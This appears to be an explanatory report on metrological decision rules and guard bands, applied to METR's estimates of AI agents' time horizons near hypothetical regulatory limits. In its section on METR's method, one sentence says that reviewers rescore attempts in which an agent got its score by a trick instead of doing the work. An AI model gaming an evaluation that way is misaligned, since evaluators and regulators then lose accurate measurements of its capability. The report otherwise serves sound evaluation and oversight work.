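# Guard bands and decision rules for AI time horizons near a limit

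## Measurement uncertainty, limits and the time horizon of an AI agent

Metrology, the science of measurement, often involves checking things against limits. A laboratory might weigh a one-kilogram standard or measure the concentration of mercury in waste water, then compare the result with the figure that a regulation allows. No measurement is exact, so a result close to the limit leaves doubt about which side the true value lies on. Metrologists handle that doubt with a decision rule, which specifies how to account for measurement uncertainty when deciding whether an item passes or fails. The rule often includes a guard band, a margin between the limit and the cutoff the laboratory uses to pass an item.

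People who test AI systems have run into the same difficulty. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes time horizons for many AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks in steps with software tools. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The error bars on these estimates have historically reached about a factor of two in each direction, as one of the method's main developers wrote on METR's website in January 2026, and they have grown wider for recent models. Suppose a rule allowed only systems with a time horizon of four hours or less, and a new system measured 3 hours 50 minutes. With an error of up to a factor of two, its true time horizon could be anywhere from 1 hour 55 minutes to 7 hours 40 minutes, and the odds that it meets the limit are only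 slightly better than even.

### True values, readings and margins

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt about a true value that remains after measurement. This definition comes from the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which introduces a suite of documents from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The true value is the value the item actually has, which nobody can observe directly. The measured value is the best estimate that the instrument and the calculation behind it can supply. It differs from the true value by an error of unknown size.

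Because the error in a measurement is unknown, metrologists describe what they know about the true value as a probability distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value is. The standard deviation of that curve is the standard uncertainty, written u. Multiplying u by a coverage factor k, usually 2, gives the expanded uncertainty U. If the curve is normal (bell-shaped) and k is 2, the range from U below the measured value to U above it has about a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

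A roadside speed check in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition of the committee's guide JCGM 106, shows how these quantities can be used to judge whether a driver was speeding. The limit is 100 km/h, and the police use a Doppler radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent of the reading. If the radar reads 104 km/h, u is about 2.1 km/h and U about 4.2 km/h, so the 95 percent range is 99.8 to 108.2 km/h. The driver was probably speeding, but a court might require more certainty.

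So the police need a second number, the reading at which they will write a ticket. In the guide's example, they want a probability of at least 99.9 percent that the car was going faster than 100 km/h. In a normal distribution, 99.9 percent of the probability lies above the point 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold reading v must therefore satisfy v − 3.09 × 0.02v = 100, which gives v = 100/(1 − 0.0618), or about 107 km/h.

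The speed limit of 100 km/h, which metrologists call the tolerance limit, is the highest true speed the law allows. The acceptance limit of 107 km/h applies to readings, and a driver whose reading is below it is not penalized. The guard band is the 7 km/h interval between the two limits.

Such a rule can lead to false acceptance, which means passing an item whose true value breaks the limit, or false rejection, which means failing an item whose true value meets it. With the threshold at 107 km/h, false rejection is very rare, since a driver truly doing 99 would get a ticket only if the radar overshot by about four standard uncertainties. But this threshold also allows a good deal of false acceptance. Someone truly doing 104 escapes a ticket more than nine times in ten. Moving the acceptance limit reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a more precise radar. A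 legislator who feared false acceptance more would put the guard band on the other side of the limit, and some rules have no guard band. The OIML text treats this choice as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict.

### The documents and the bodies behind them

Seven international organizations, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the OIML, set up the JCGM in 1997. The director of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures chairs it. JCGM 106, published in 2012, gives the mathematics for deciding whether an item passes or fails. It covers the simple case of one measured property with one or two limits, where the only choice is to accept or reject the item.

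The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), an association of the bodies that vouch for laboratories' competence, published a shorter text for laboratories, their customers and regulators. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), known as ILAC-G8, explains how to choose a decision rule and refers readers to JCGM 106 for the mathematics. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) took over the work of ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum on 1 January 2026 and continues to recognise accreditations from the old arrangements.

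*General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC 17025:2017), which ISO confirmed in August 2023, requires a laboratory that states pass or fail to document its decision rule and take into account the rule's risk of false acceptance and false rejection. Unless the specification already contains the rule, the laboratory must also agree on it with the customer and name it in the report.

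ILAC gives another reason to choose the decision rule before measuring. The same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, so what it means to conform depends on the rule. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the reading could therefore choose the result. For example, the AI system at 3 hours 50 minutes would pass a four-hour limit with no guard band but fail with a half-hour one.

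### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon using a task suite, a fixed set of about 170 timed tasks. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds or less. A task in the middle of the range, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

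Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity first attempted most of the tasks while being timed. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no successful timing and estimated the length themselves.

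Each agent attempts every task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task, and the current procedure uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new estimates. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, and for tasks with a graded score it sets the passing threshold at human level. On the eight-hour research problems, for instance, an agent in the 2025 study passed only if it reached the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours, so partial progress counted as failure. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent got its score by a trick instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

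The passes and failures go into a logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probability to yes-or-no data. For each agent METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability, which is close to 0 when x is large and negative, one half when x is 0, and close to 1 when x is large and positive. The regression estimates h, the time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task's length equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

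Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, has a 50 percent time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent time horizon of around 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts success four times in five. With natural logarithms, those two figures give a β of about 1. If β is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The predicted chance of success is then 59/(59 + 240), or about 20 percent, for a four-hour task and about 11 percent for an eight-hour task. The agent still completes some tasks several times longer than its 50 percent horizon, and it fails at some that are much shorter.

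A decision rule needs both the time horizon estimated from the fitted curve and the uncertainty of that estimate. METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for the wider population and repeatedly draws new samples from it. For each sample, the computer picks task families (groups of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It picks with replacement, so some items appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. Fitting a curve to each sample gives a new horizon, h. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and used the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons as the 95 percent confidence interval. Sampling by family matters because an agent that can make one crossword can probably make another, so treating the tasks as independent would make the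 interval too narrow.

The resulting interval can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January 2026 note leaves open whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval extends three hours below the estimate and more than fifteen above it, but it looks more symmetric in ratios, since the lower end is smaller than the estimate by a factor of 2.7 and the upper end is larger by a factor of 4.2. Logarithms turn ratios into distances, so taking the natural logarithm of the time horizon (the log-horizon) brings the error closest to the symmetric bell curve that JCGM 106 uses in most of its examples.

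Even this wide interval omits some sources of uncertainty. METR (2026) found that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, widened the intervals by 14 percent by accounting for uncertainty in the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, got better predictions after dropping the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

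METR (2026) also moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models on it. The new figures generally fell inside the old confidence intervals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, came out on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used as worked cases below predate that update.

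### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human takes to do a task, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. A time horizon of four hours therefore does not mean that an agent can run unattended for four hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer would build up through many small revisions. A cap on running time would be a different rule from a limit on time horizon, and an agent with a very long time horizon could satisfy it.

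A time horizon is an average over a collection of tasks, so an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length does not necessarily have an even chance at each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed on every attempt at another third, and its results varied between attempts only on the rest. A different collection of tasks can also give a very different time horizon. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, while those for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software.

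A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish within an hour. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as finding a fault in a complicated system where each repair exposes the next problem. It also measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the work. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

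### Limits stated in hours

Kwa and colleagues point out that many developers of advanced AI have committed to basing their safeguards on measurements of specific capabilities. A time horizon is an obvious candidate for such a measurement because it is a single number in a familiar unit. The limits of 4, 8 and 24 hours in the cases below are hypothetical. The calculations that apply metrological rules to AI models were made for this report as illustrations and do not come from METR or the metrology bodies.

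Each of these limits is an upper limit on the true 50 percent time horizon. False acceptance means classing a system as under the limit when it is over, which could leave a capable system without the safeguards the rule requires. False rejection means the reverse, and would cost a developer money or delay a product for no reason. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the leading models would go from the lowest of the three limits to the highest in about a year and a half, so it would not be unusual for a new system to measure close to one of them.

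Whether metrological rules fit an AI agent depends partly on what counts as measurement. JCGM takes a broad view, in which the process may be essentially computational and the object virtual, but it asks for comparison with a standard. In METR's method, timed human work is that standard. The procedures in JCGM 106 have stricter conditions. They assume a single quantity, defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value, and a result already corrected for all known significant systematic effects. A car's speed easily meets the first condition. For an AI agent, the true value depends on which tasks count, how METR sets up the agent's tools, and whose working time sets the scale. A limit of "four hours" alone would leave these choices open, so the rule would also have to name the task suite and the test procedure.

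## Testing a Zener diode against a voltage limit

A Zener diode blocks current in one direction until the reverse voltage across it reaches the breakdown voltage. Circuit designers use the diode to hold a voltage steady, so they need to know its breakdown voltage. The OIML edition of JCGM 106 describes a test of one such diode. The specification requires a breakdown voltage no greater than −5.40 V, where the minus sign means the voltage is reversed. A laboratory measures −5.47 V, with a standard uncertainty u of 0.05 V.

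The diode measured −5.47 V, which is 0.07 V below the upper limit of −5.40 V. But the expanded uncertainty U is 0.10 V, so the 95 percent range runs from −5.57 to −5.37 V and includes the limit.

### The probability that the diode conforms

The normal curve for the diode's true breakdown voltage is centered on −5.47 V and has a standard deviation of 0.05 V. The diode conforms if its true value is −5.40 V or lower. The conformance probability is therefore the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of −5.40 V.

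To find that share, the laboratory expresses the distance between the reading and the limit as a number of standard uncertainties:

z = (limit − measured value)/u = (−5.40 + 5.47)/0.05 = 1.40

The standard normal distribution function, written Φ(z), gives the share of a normal curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(1.40) is about 0.92, so the diode has a 92 percent probability of meeting its specification. When the curve is normal, the probability of meeting any upper limit is Φ((limit − measured value)/u). For a lower limit, it is Φ((measured value − limit)/u).

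A reading exactly on the limit gives a z of 0 and a conformance probability of 50 percent. As z increases, the probability rises quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching 90 percent at a z of 1.28, 95 percent at 1.64 and 99 percent at 2.33. For this diode, a 95 percent probability would have required a reading of about −5.48 V, and 99 percent about −5.52 V.

If the laboratory passes the diode, the probability that the verdict is wrong is about 8 percent. Metrologists call this the specific risk because it concerns one item with one reading. If the laboratory fails the diode on the same reading, the specific risk is the probability that the diode is good, which is 92 percent.

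The 92 percent figure assumes that the laboratory knew very little about the diode beforehand and that it knows u well. JCGM 106 uses Bayes' theorem to combine earlier knowledge with the new reading, so a laboratory that knew the factory's diodes almost always break down near −5.60 V would be more than 92 percent confident. When u comes from only a handful of repeated readings, the t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, describes the uncertainty better. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, gives an example in which a motor oil sample's conformance probability drops from 66 to 59 percent once the calculation allows for an uncertainty estimated with three degrees of freedom (as from four readings). The same correction would lower the diode's probability from 92 to about 87 percent.

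### One reading under seven rules

Turning a conformance probability into a verdict requires a decision rule. ILAC tabulates decision rules that differ in the width of the guard band, w, expressed as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty. Subtracting w from the limit gives the acceptance limit. The first three columns below reproduce ILAC's table, and the last two apply each rule to the diode.

| Rule | Guard band w | Ceiling on specific risk | Acceptance limit for the diode | Verdict at −5.47 V |
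|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sigma | 3U | False acceptance below 1 in a million | −5.70 V | Fail |
| 3 sigma | 1.5U | False acceptance below 0.16% | −5.55 V | Fail |
| ILAC-G8, 2009 edition | U | False acceptance below 2.5% | −5.50 V | Fail |
| ISO 14253-1:2017 | 0.83U | False acceptance below 5% | −5.483 V | Fail |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | False acceptance below 50% | −5.40 V | Pass |
| Uncritical | −U | False rejection below 2.5% | −5.30 V | Pass |
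| Customer defined | rU | Depends on r | −5.40 V − 0.10r V | Pass if r is 0.7 or less |

The ceilings follow from the normal curve. The riskiest diode a rule can pass reads exactly at the acceptance limit. That reading is a distance w inside the specification, so z is w/u and the probability that the diode is bad is 1 − Φ(w/u). When w equals U, which is 2u, this is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3 percent. ILAC's figure of 2.5 percent comes from a multiplier of 1.96, which gives 95 percent coverage. A 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent of the curve beyond each end, and only the part beyond the specification limit can make a pass wrong.

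With w equal to 0.83U, or 1.66u, the same calculation gives 1 − Φ(1.66), just under 5 percent. A guard band of 1.645u would give 5 percent. Some of the ceilings in the table are much looser than necessary. For example, a guard band of 3U is six standard uncertainties wide, and the normal probability beyond that point is about one in a billion.

A customer may choose a ceiling of 8.1 percent or more on the chance that the diode is outside the limit, and the diode would then pass. UKAS gives the example of a machine that can shred branches up to 50 mm thick. Its owner measures branches with a caliper whose standard uncertainty is 5 mm and tolerates a 10 percent chance that a branch is too big. The multiplier for 10 percent is 1.28, so the owner should accept branches that measure up to 50 − 1.28 × 5 = 43.6 mm. With the same 10 percent ceiling, the diode's acceptance limit would be −5.464 V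 and it would pass by 6 mV. UKAS also runs the diode test with a ceiling of 0.5 percent, which puts the acceptance limit at −5.53 V, and the diode clearly fails.

The 0.83U rule comes from ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), the third edition of ISO 14253-1, which ISO confirmed in 2023. The standard covers the dimensions of machined parts and the errors of measuring equipment, so applying it to a diode here is only an illustration. The 1998 and 2013 editions had a default guard band of U. Before the change, Shakarji and Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* that moving away from a universal guard band of 100 percent of U could have important consequences for metrology.

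An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), an identical Indian edition of the 2017 text, explains why the rule changed. The older rule was based on coverage probability, the chance that an interval around the reading contains the true value, but a buyer wants the conformance probability, the chance that the part is within its limits. When the permitted range is wide compared with the uncertainty, a part near one end is very unlikely to lie beyond the other, so a guard band of 1.65u is enough for 95 percent conformance. The older guard band of 2u gave more assurance than the stated 95 percent and, according to the annex, could raise production costs unnecessarily. For the diode, the change would move the acceptance limit by less than 0.02 V, which is too little for it to pass.

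### Simple acceptance and shared risk

Simple acceptance, also called shared risk, has no guard band, so the acceptance limit and the limit are the same. OIML explains the name "shared risk" by the agreement between the producer and the user to accept any item that measures within the limit, and so share the consequences of wrong verdicts. ILAC explains it by the probabilities. If a diode reads exactly −5.40 V, half of the curve lies on each side of the limit, so the laboratory passes a diode that is as likely to be bad as good. A diode that reads slightly higher fails with nearly the same odds. The chance that a verdict is wrong is therefore at most about 50 percent, whether the diode passes or fails.

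*Statements of conformity provided by laboratories* (Čop, 2023) assigns the risk of a wrong decision to whoever specifies the decision rule. In laboratory work, that is the customer, who has either chosen the rule or agreed to it, so the laboratory bears none of the risk. A customer who receives a pass on the diode under simple acceptance has accepted an 8 percent chance that it does not meet the voltage limit, even if no one calculated that figure.

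The 50 percent risk applies only exactly at a limit, and the risk falls quickly further inside. UKAS compares two rules for a material whose surface roughness must lie between 1.5 and 1.9, measured with a standard uncertainty (u) of 0.05. One rule is simple acceptance, and the other has a guard band of 2u at each end. Simple acceptance passes a reading of 1.9 with a 50 percent risk of error. The risk is 16 percent at 1.85, 2.3 percent at 1.8 and 0.14 percent at 1.75. The two rules disagree only about readings in the guard bands, so the choice between them makes little practical difference if few samples fall there. How often items fall near a limit depends on the whole population (covered in the resistor case below).

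Some customers ask laboratories to ignore uncertainty under simple acceptance, but UKAS argues that an accredited laboratory must refuse. It gives the example of a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 and a reading of 0.5. If u is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms, but the probability that it conforms is 37 percent if u is 2 and 8 percent if u is 10. A rule based only on the reading would pass the item in all three cases. Some people reply that the customer has agreed to bear the risk, but UKAS answers that nobody can agree to a risk whose size cannot be defined.

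The diode shows a milder version of the problem, because it has only one limit. If the laboratory had used a voltmeter with a standard uncertainty of 5 V, the conformance probability for the reading of −5.47 V would have fallen to about 51 percent, but the diode would still have passed under simple acceptance. UKAS therefore allows simple acceptance as part of a valid decision rule only with a condition on uncertainty. For example, the laboratory and its customer might agree that the diode passes if it reads −5.40 V or lower and U is no more than 0.10 V.

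In UKAS's experience, customers who want to ignore uncertainty usually have some idea of how good a measurement they expect, and the laboratory's job is to get that into the contract. UKAS gives the example of a thread that has to hold a load of 10 N. The laboratory explains that it can measure the load to within 0.1 N and offers to apply 10.1 N instead. The customer agrees, having assumed that an accredited laboratory would measure well enough. A thread that survives the test then has only a 2.3 percent chance of having carried less than 10 N.

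Simple acceptance is still widely used when uncertainty is capped. OIML mentions the verification of measuring instruments, where the expanded uncertainty may be no more than a third of the permitted error. Electrical testing laboratories often follow what the International Electrotechnical Commission calls the accuracy method. They use good equipment, keep conditions such as temperature and humidity within set bounds, and then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible without calculating it. Čop notes that European drinking-water law specifies how well a laboratory must be able to measure, and that its result is then compared directly with the limit.

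Simple acceptance also makes sense when a specification already includes a margin for measurement uncertainty, because a guard band would count the same uncertainty twice. ILAC tells laboratories that further guard banding is unnecessary in such cases, though it can be hard to tell whether a published limit includes a margin. ISO 10576, *Statistical methods* (2022), recommends keeping uncertainty out of the limit, so that the limit describes only what is permissible and the decision rule accounts for measurement uncertainty.

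### Guarded acceptance and guarded rejection

In guarded acceptance the guard band lies inside the limit, so an item has to measure better than the specification requires. This protects the user. A designer whose circuit would burn out if a diode broke down at −5.35 V would want the acceptance limit at −5.50 V or lower, even if the manufacturer had to throw away some good diodes.

Guarded rejection puts the acceptance limit outside the specification and protects whoever would suffer from a fail. With a guard band of U on that side, the diode's acceptance limit would be −5.30 V. A diode that read −5.35 V would pass, with only a 16 percent probability of meeting its specification. This rule would be unusual for buying diodes, but it is normal for imposing penalties, as with the speeding driver who gets a ticket only at 107 km/h.

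OIML gives another example, from food safety. Nandrolone, an anabolic steroid, is banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, but some animals produce it naturally, so the rules set a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per liter. A laboratory that screens samples wants to be 95 percent sure that a suspect sample is above the threshold. It adds a known amount of the drug to ten clean samples, measures them, and gets a standard deviation of 0.20. Because it tested only ten samples, it takes the multiplier from the t-distribution, which gives 1.83 instead of 1.645. The guard band is therefore 1.83 × 0.20, or 0.37. The laboratory treats only samples that measure 2.37 or above as suspect, and those get a confirmation test before anyone acts on them.

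For pesticide residues in food, European guidance likewise treats a legal maximum as exceeded only if the reading is above it by more than the expanded uncertainty. Čop says this gives at least 97.5 percent confidence that the true value is over the maximum. The rule protects growers and importers from false accusations, but food somewhat over the maximum will often pass. A regulator more concerned with protecting consumers would have to lower the maximum or move the guard band.

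Sometimes the same person bears both kinds of error and can choose a rule according to which is worse. UKAS gives the example of a gold miner who sorts ore by density. The miner would much rather examine a thousand worthless rocks than discard one made of gold, so the miner keeps any sample with at least a 0.5 percent chance of reaching gold's density of 19,320 kg per cubic meter. With a standard uncertainty of 1,000 kg per cubic meter, the miner keeps everything that measures 16,744 or more. Almost every rock near that cutoff is a false acceptance, but the rule still works for the miner because a later test will remove them.

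The two kinds of guard band can apply to the same item when a supplier and a customer both measure it. Under ISO 14253-1, uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove conformity or nonconformity, unless the two have agreed otherwise. A supplier who wants to show that the diode conforms needs a reading of about −5.48 V or lower. A customer who wants to return it as faulty needs a reading of about −5.32 V or higher, assuming the same standard uncertainty of 0.05 V. A party with a better voltmeter needs a smaller margin, which gives both parties a reason to improve their measurements.

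The standard calls the range between those two readings the uncertainty zone. The reading of −5.47 V falls inside it, so the supplier cannot prove that the diode conforms, and a customer who got the same reading could not prove that it doesn't. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition points out that a reseller, which is the customer in one transaction and the supplier in the next, might be able neither to return a part to the factory nor to prove to its own buyer that the part conforms. It suggests that the reseller rely on the original supplier's proof of conformity instead of its own measurement.

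### When the result is inconclusive

A plain pass or fail doesn't show how close the reading was to the limit, so some rules allow more verdicts. ILAC describes a four-way statement with a guard band on each side of the limit. If both bands have a width of U, the diode gets a pass at −5.50 V or lower, a conditional pass from there up to −5.40 V, a conditional fail up to −5.30 V, and a fail above that. At −5.47 V, it gets a conditional pass. The customer's report would state that the reading was within the specification but part of the uncertainty interval was outside it.

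The conditional verdicts cover a wide range of risk. ILAC warns that the specific risk of a conditional pass can be as high as 50 percent. For a diode just short of a full pass, it is a little over 2 percent. The words "conditional pass" alone don't distinguish these cases, so the reading and its uncertainty have to come with the verdict. UKAS uses different thresholds for the same diode. It accepts a diode with a conformance probability of at least 95 percent, rejects one at 90 percent or less, and calls anything between "undetermined." This diode's conformance probability is 92 percent, so the tester puts it aside.

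Under ISO 10576, a laboratory may declare conformity only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the permitted range, and non-conformity only if the whole interval lies outside it. The diode's interval, from −5.57 to −5.37 V, contains the limit, so the laboratory can declare neither. The guideline then recommends measuring again and suitably combining the two results. If the combined interval still contains the limit, the laboratory reports that the test was inconclusive.

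Suppose the laboratory measures the diode again with the same uncertainty and averages the two readings. If their errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the average is 0.05/√2, or about 0.035 V, and U shrinks to 0.071 V. The average then has to be −5.471 V or lower for the whole interval to lie below the limit. The diode would pass with a second reading of −5.48 V, but the result would still be inconclusive with one of −5.46 V.

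Averaging helps only if the second measurement's error is independent of the first's. If most of the 0.05 V came from a voltmeter with a faulty calibration, both readings would be off by the same amount, and the laboratory would learn very little from repeating the test. ISO 10576 allows the two stages to use different procedures, and even allows the second result to be used without the first, so the laboratory could switch to a better instrument.

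A second measurement makes both correct and incorrect passes more common. If the measurement errors are independent, a diode whose true breakdown voltage is −5.47 V would pass about 27 percent of the time after one measurement and about 53 percent of the time under the two-stage procedure. A diode just outside the limit would pass about 3.8 percent of the time instead of 2.3 percent. ISO acknowledges this trade-off and provides a one-stage procedure for anyone who cannot accept the extra false acceptances.

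The scope of ISO 10576 explicitly excludes what to do with an item whose test stays inconclusive. Someone still has to decide whether to install the diode, and other rules settle this by assigning the burden of proof. Under ISO 14253-1, a diode in the uncertainty zone counts as rejected if the aim was to prove conformity and as accepted if the aim was to prove non-conformity. A contract can also require doubtful items to be retested, but it needs to specify how many times, since a supplier who could keep measuring until a reading passed would eventually get almost any borderline diode accepted.

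A laboratory can report −5.47 V with its uncertainty, without saying whether the diode meets the limit, and let the customer decide how to use it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to judge conformity only if the customer asks, and UKAS notes that for most calibrations customers don't ask. Reporting only the measurement suits a customer who understands the numbers and has several possible uses for the diode. It is less useful to a regulator, who needs the same reading to lead to the same consequence every time.

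### The good diodes that fail

Guarded acceptance fails many good items. The diode in the example is 92 percent likely to meet its specification, but a guard band of U fails it. If its true breakdown voltage is −5.47 V, a laboratory using that guard band would fail it about 73 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent under simple acceptance. A diode would need a true value of about −5.58 V to have a 95 percent chance of passing, so a manufacturer would have to aim well beyond what the specification requires. ILAC adds that a fail can also be expensive for the customer. When a company's test equipment fails calibration, the company has to find out which products it tested with that equipment, and may have to recall them.

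The previous edition of ISO 10576 (ISO, 2003) defended the practice on the grounds that once a laboratory has declared an item conforming, later measurements should not overturn the verdict, even if they are more precise. A buyer who installs the diode because it passed should not learn a year later, from a better voltmeter, that it was faulty all along. Keeping the risk of such a reversal small for every item that passes means tolerating a large risk that an item only just within the limit will fail. The 2022 edition still accepts this consequence.

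This is a good argument for having a guard band when a pass needs to be dependable, but it does not show how wide the band should be, which depends on the loss from each kind of error. If p is the conformance probability, passing the diode has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false acceptance, and failing it has an expected loss of p times the loss from a false rejection. Passing has the lower expected loss if the loss from a false acceptance is less than p/(1 − p) times the loss from a false rejection. For the diode, p is 0.92, so p/(1 − p) is about 11.

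By the same reasoning, each rule implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. Simple acceptance is right when the errors are equally costly. The 95 percent rule fits a false acceptance that costs 19 times as much as a false rejection, and a guard band of 2u fits a ratio of about 43. The widest guard band in ILAC's table might be justified for a diode worth a few cents that could ruin an expensive instrument, but it would be wasteful in a toy, where a bad diode means a cheap replacement. OIML observes that the choice can be calculated directly with a suitable economic model. However, many laboratories do not know what their customers will use an item for, which is one reason default rules exist.

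The objection is much weaker if the laboratory can reduce its measurement uncertainty. Averaging four independent readings would halve the standard uncertainty to 0.025 V, and a guard band of U would then put the acceptance limit at −5.45 V. A diode with a true value of −5.47 V would fail about 21 percent of the time instead of 73 percent, and the maximum probability of false acceptance would stay at 2.3 percent. The extra readings take time and money, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how many diodes are close to the limit and how much it costs to discard one.

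## Setting a guard band for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a four-hour limit

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation estimating that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Suppose a regulation allowed only models with a time horizon of four hours or less. The estimate is well below that limit, but the upper end of the interval is almost two hours above it. The guard bands below for this hypothetical limit are this report's own calculations.

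### From a published interval to a standard uncertainty

The estimate of 162 minutes is 87 minutes above the lower end of the interval and 188 minutes below the upper end. A normal curve centered on the estimate is symmetric, so it cannot match both ends. If a tester took half the interval's width, about 137 minutes, as the expanded uncertainty, the 95 percent range would run from about 25 to 300 minutes, which is about 50 minutes too low at both ends.

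However, the interval is symmetric in ratios, because the estimate is 2.16 times the lower end and the upper end is 2.16 times the estimate. The natural logarithms of 75, 162 and 350 are 4.32, 5.09 and 5.86, so the logarithm of the estimate is 0.77 from the logarithm of each end. A normal distribution for the logarithm of the horizon therefore fits the published interval almost exactly.

The middle 95 percent of a normal curve extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean, or 3.92 in total. Dividing the width of the interval on the log scale by 3.92 gives the standard uncertainty:

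u = ln(upper end/lower end)/3.92 = ln(350/75)/3.92 = 0.393

This u has no unit because it describes a ratio. Since e^0.393 is about 1.48, there is about a 68 percent probability that the true time horizon is within a factor of 1.48 of the estimate, or between 109 and 240 minutes.

Analytical chemists use the same method for measurements with large errors. *Uncertainty factor* (Ramsey and Ellison, 2015) proposed stating uncertainty as a number by which to multiply and divide the measured value, because the plausible values are sometimes roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal curve). *Why do we need the uncertainty factor?* (Ramsey, 2019) recommends the factor especially when the expanded uncertainty is more than about 20 percent of the measured value. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, half the width of the interval is 85 percent of the estimate.

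Ramsey's example is lead in the soil of a contaminated 30-hectare site. Surveyors took samples at 100 places and a second sample at ten of them. At four of those ten, the two samples differed by a factor of 1.5 or more because the lead was spread unevenly. The standard uncertainty of the logarithms was 0.48, which gives a 95 percent factor of about 2.6. A reading of 300 mg/kg therefore has a range of about 115 to 784 mg/kg. The expanded uncertainty calculated from the original concentrations was 84 percent, which would have given a range of about 48 to 552 mg/kg. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a factor of 2.16, so it is somewhat more precise, in relative terms, than one of those soil readings.

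### Dividing the limit instead of subtracting from it

A rule that caps the risk of false acceptance at 5 percent needs a guard band of 1.645u, as in the diode case. On the log scale that is 1.645 × 0.393, or 0.646. Subtracting 0.646 from the logarithm of the limit is the same as dividing the limit itself by e^0.646, so

acceptance limit = limit/e^(1.645u) = 240/1.91 = 126 minutes

The model would pass a four-hour limit only if its measured time horizon were 2 hours 6 minutes or less. The acceptance limit is 4 hours 11 minutes for an eight-hour limit and about 12 hours 34 minutes for a 24-hour limit. Each acceptance limit comes from dividing the limit by 1.91, so the guard band grows with the limit, from 1 hour 54 minutes at four hours to 3 hours 49 minutes at eight.

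The police radar would also have needed a wider guard band in km/h at a higher speed limit, though on a much smaller scale, because its standard uncertainty was 2 percent of the reading. With errors that small, multiplying the limit by a factor gives almost the same threshold as adding a guard band to it. The factor e^(3.09 × 0.02) gives 106.4 km/h, compared with 106.6 from the formula in JCGM 106.

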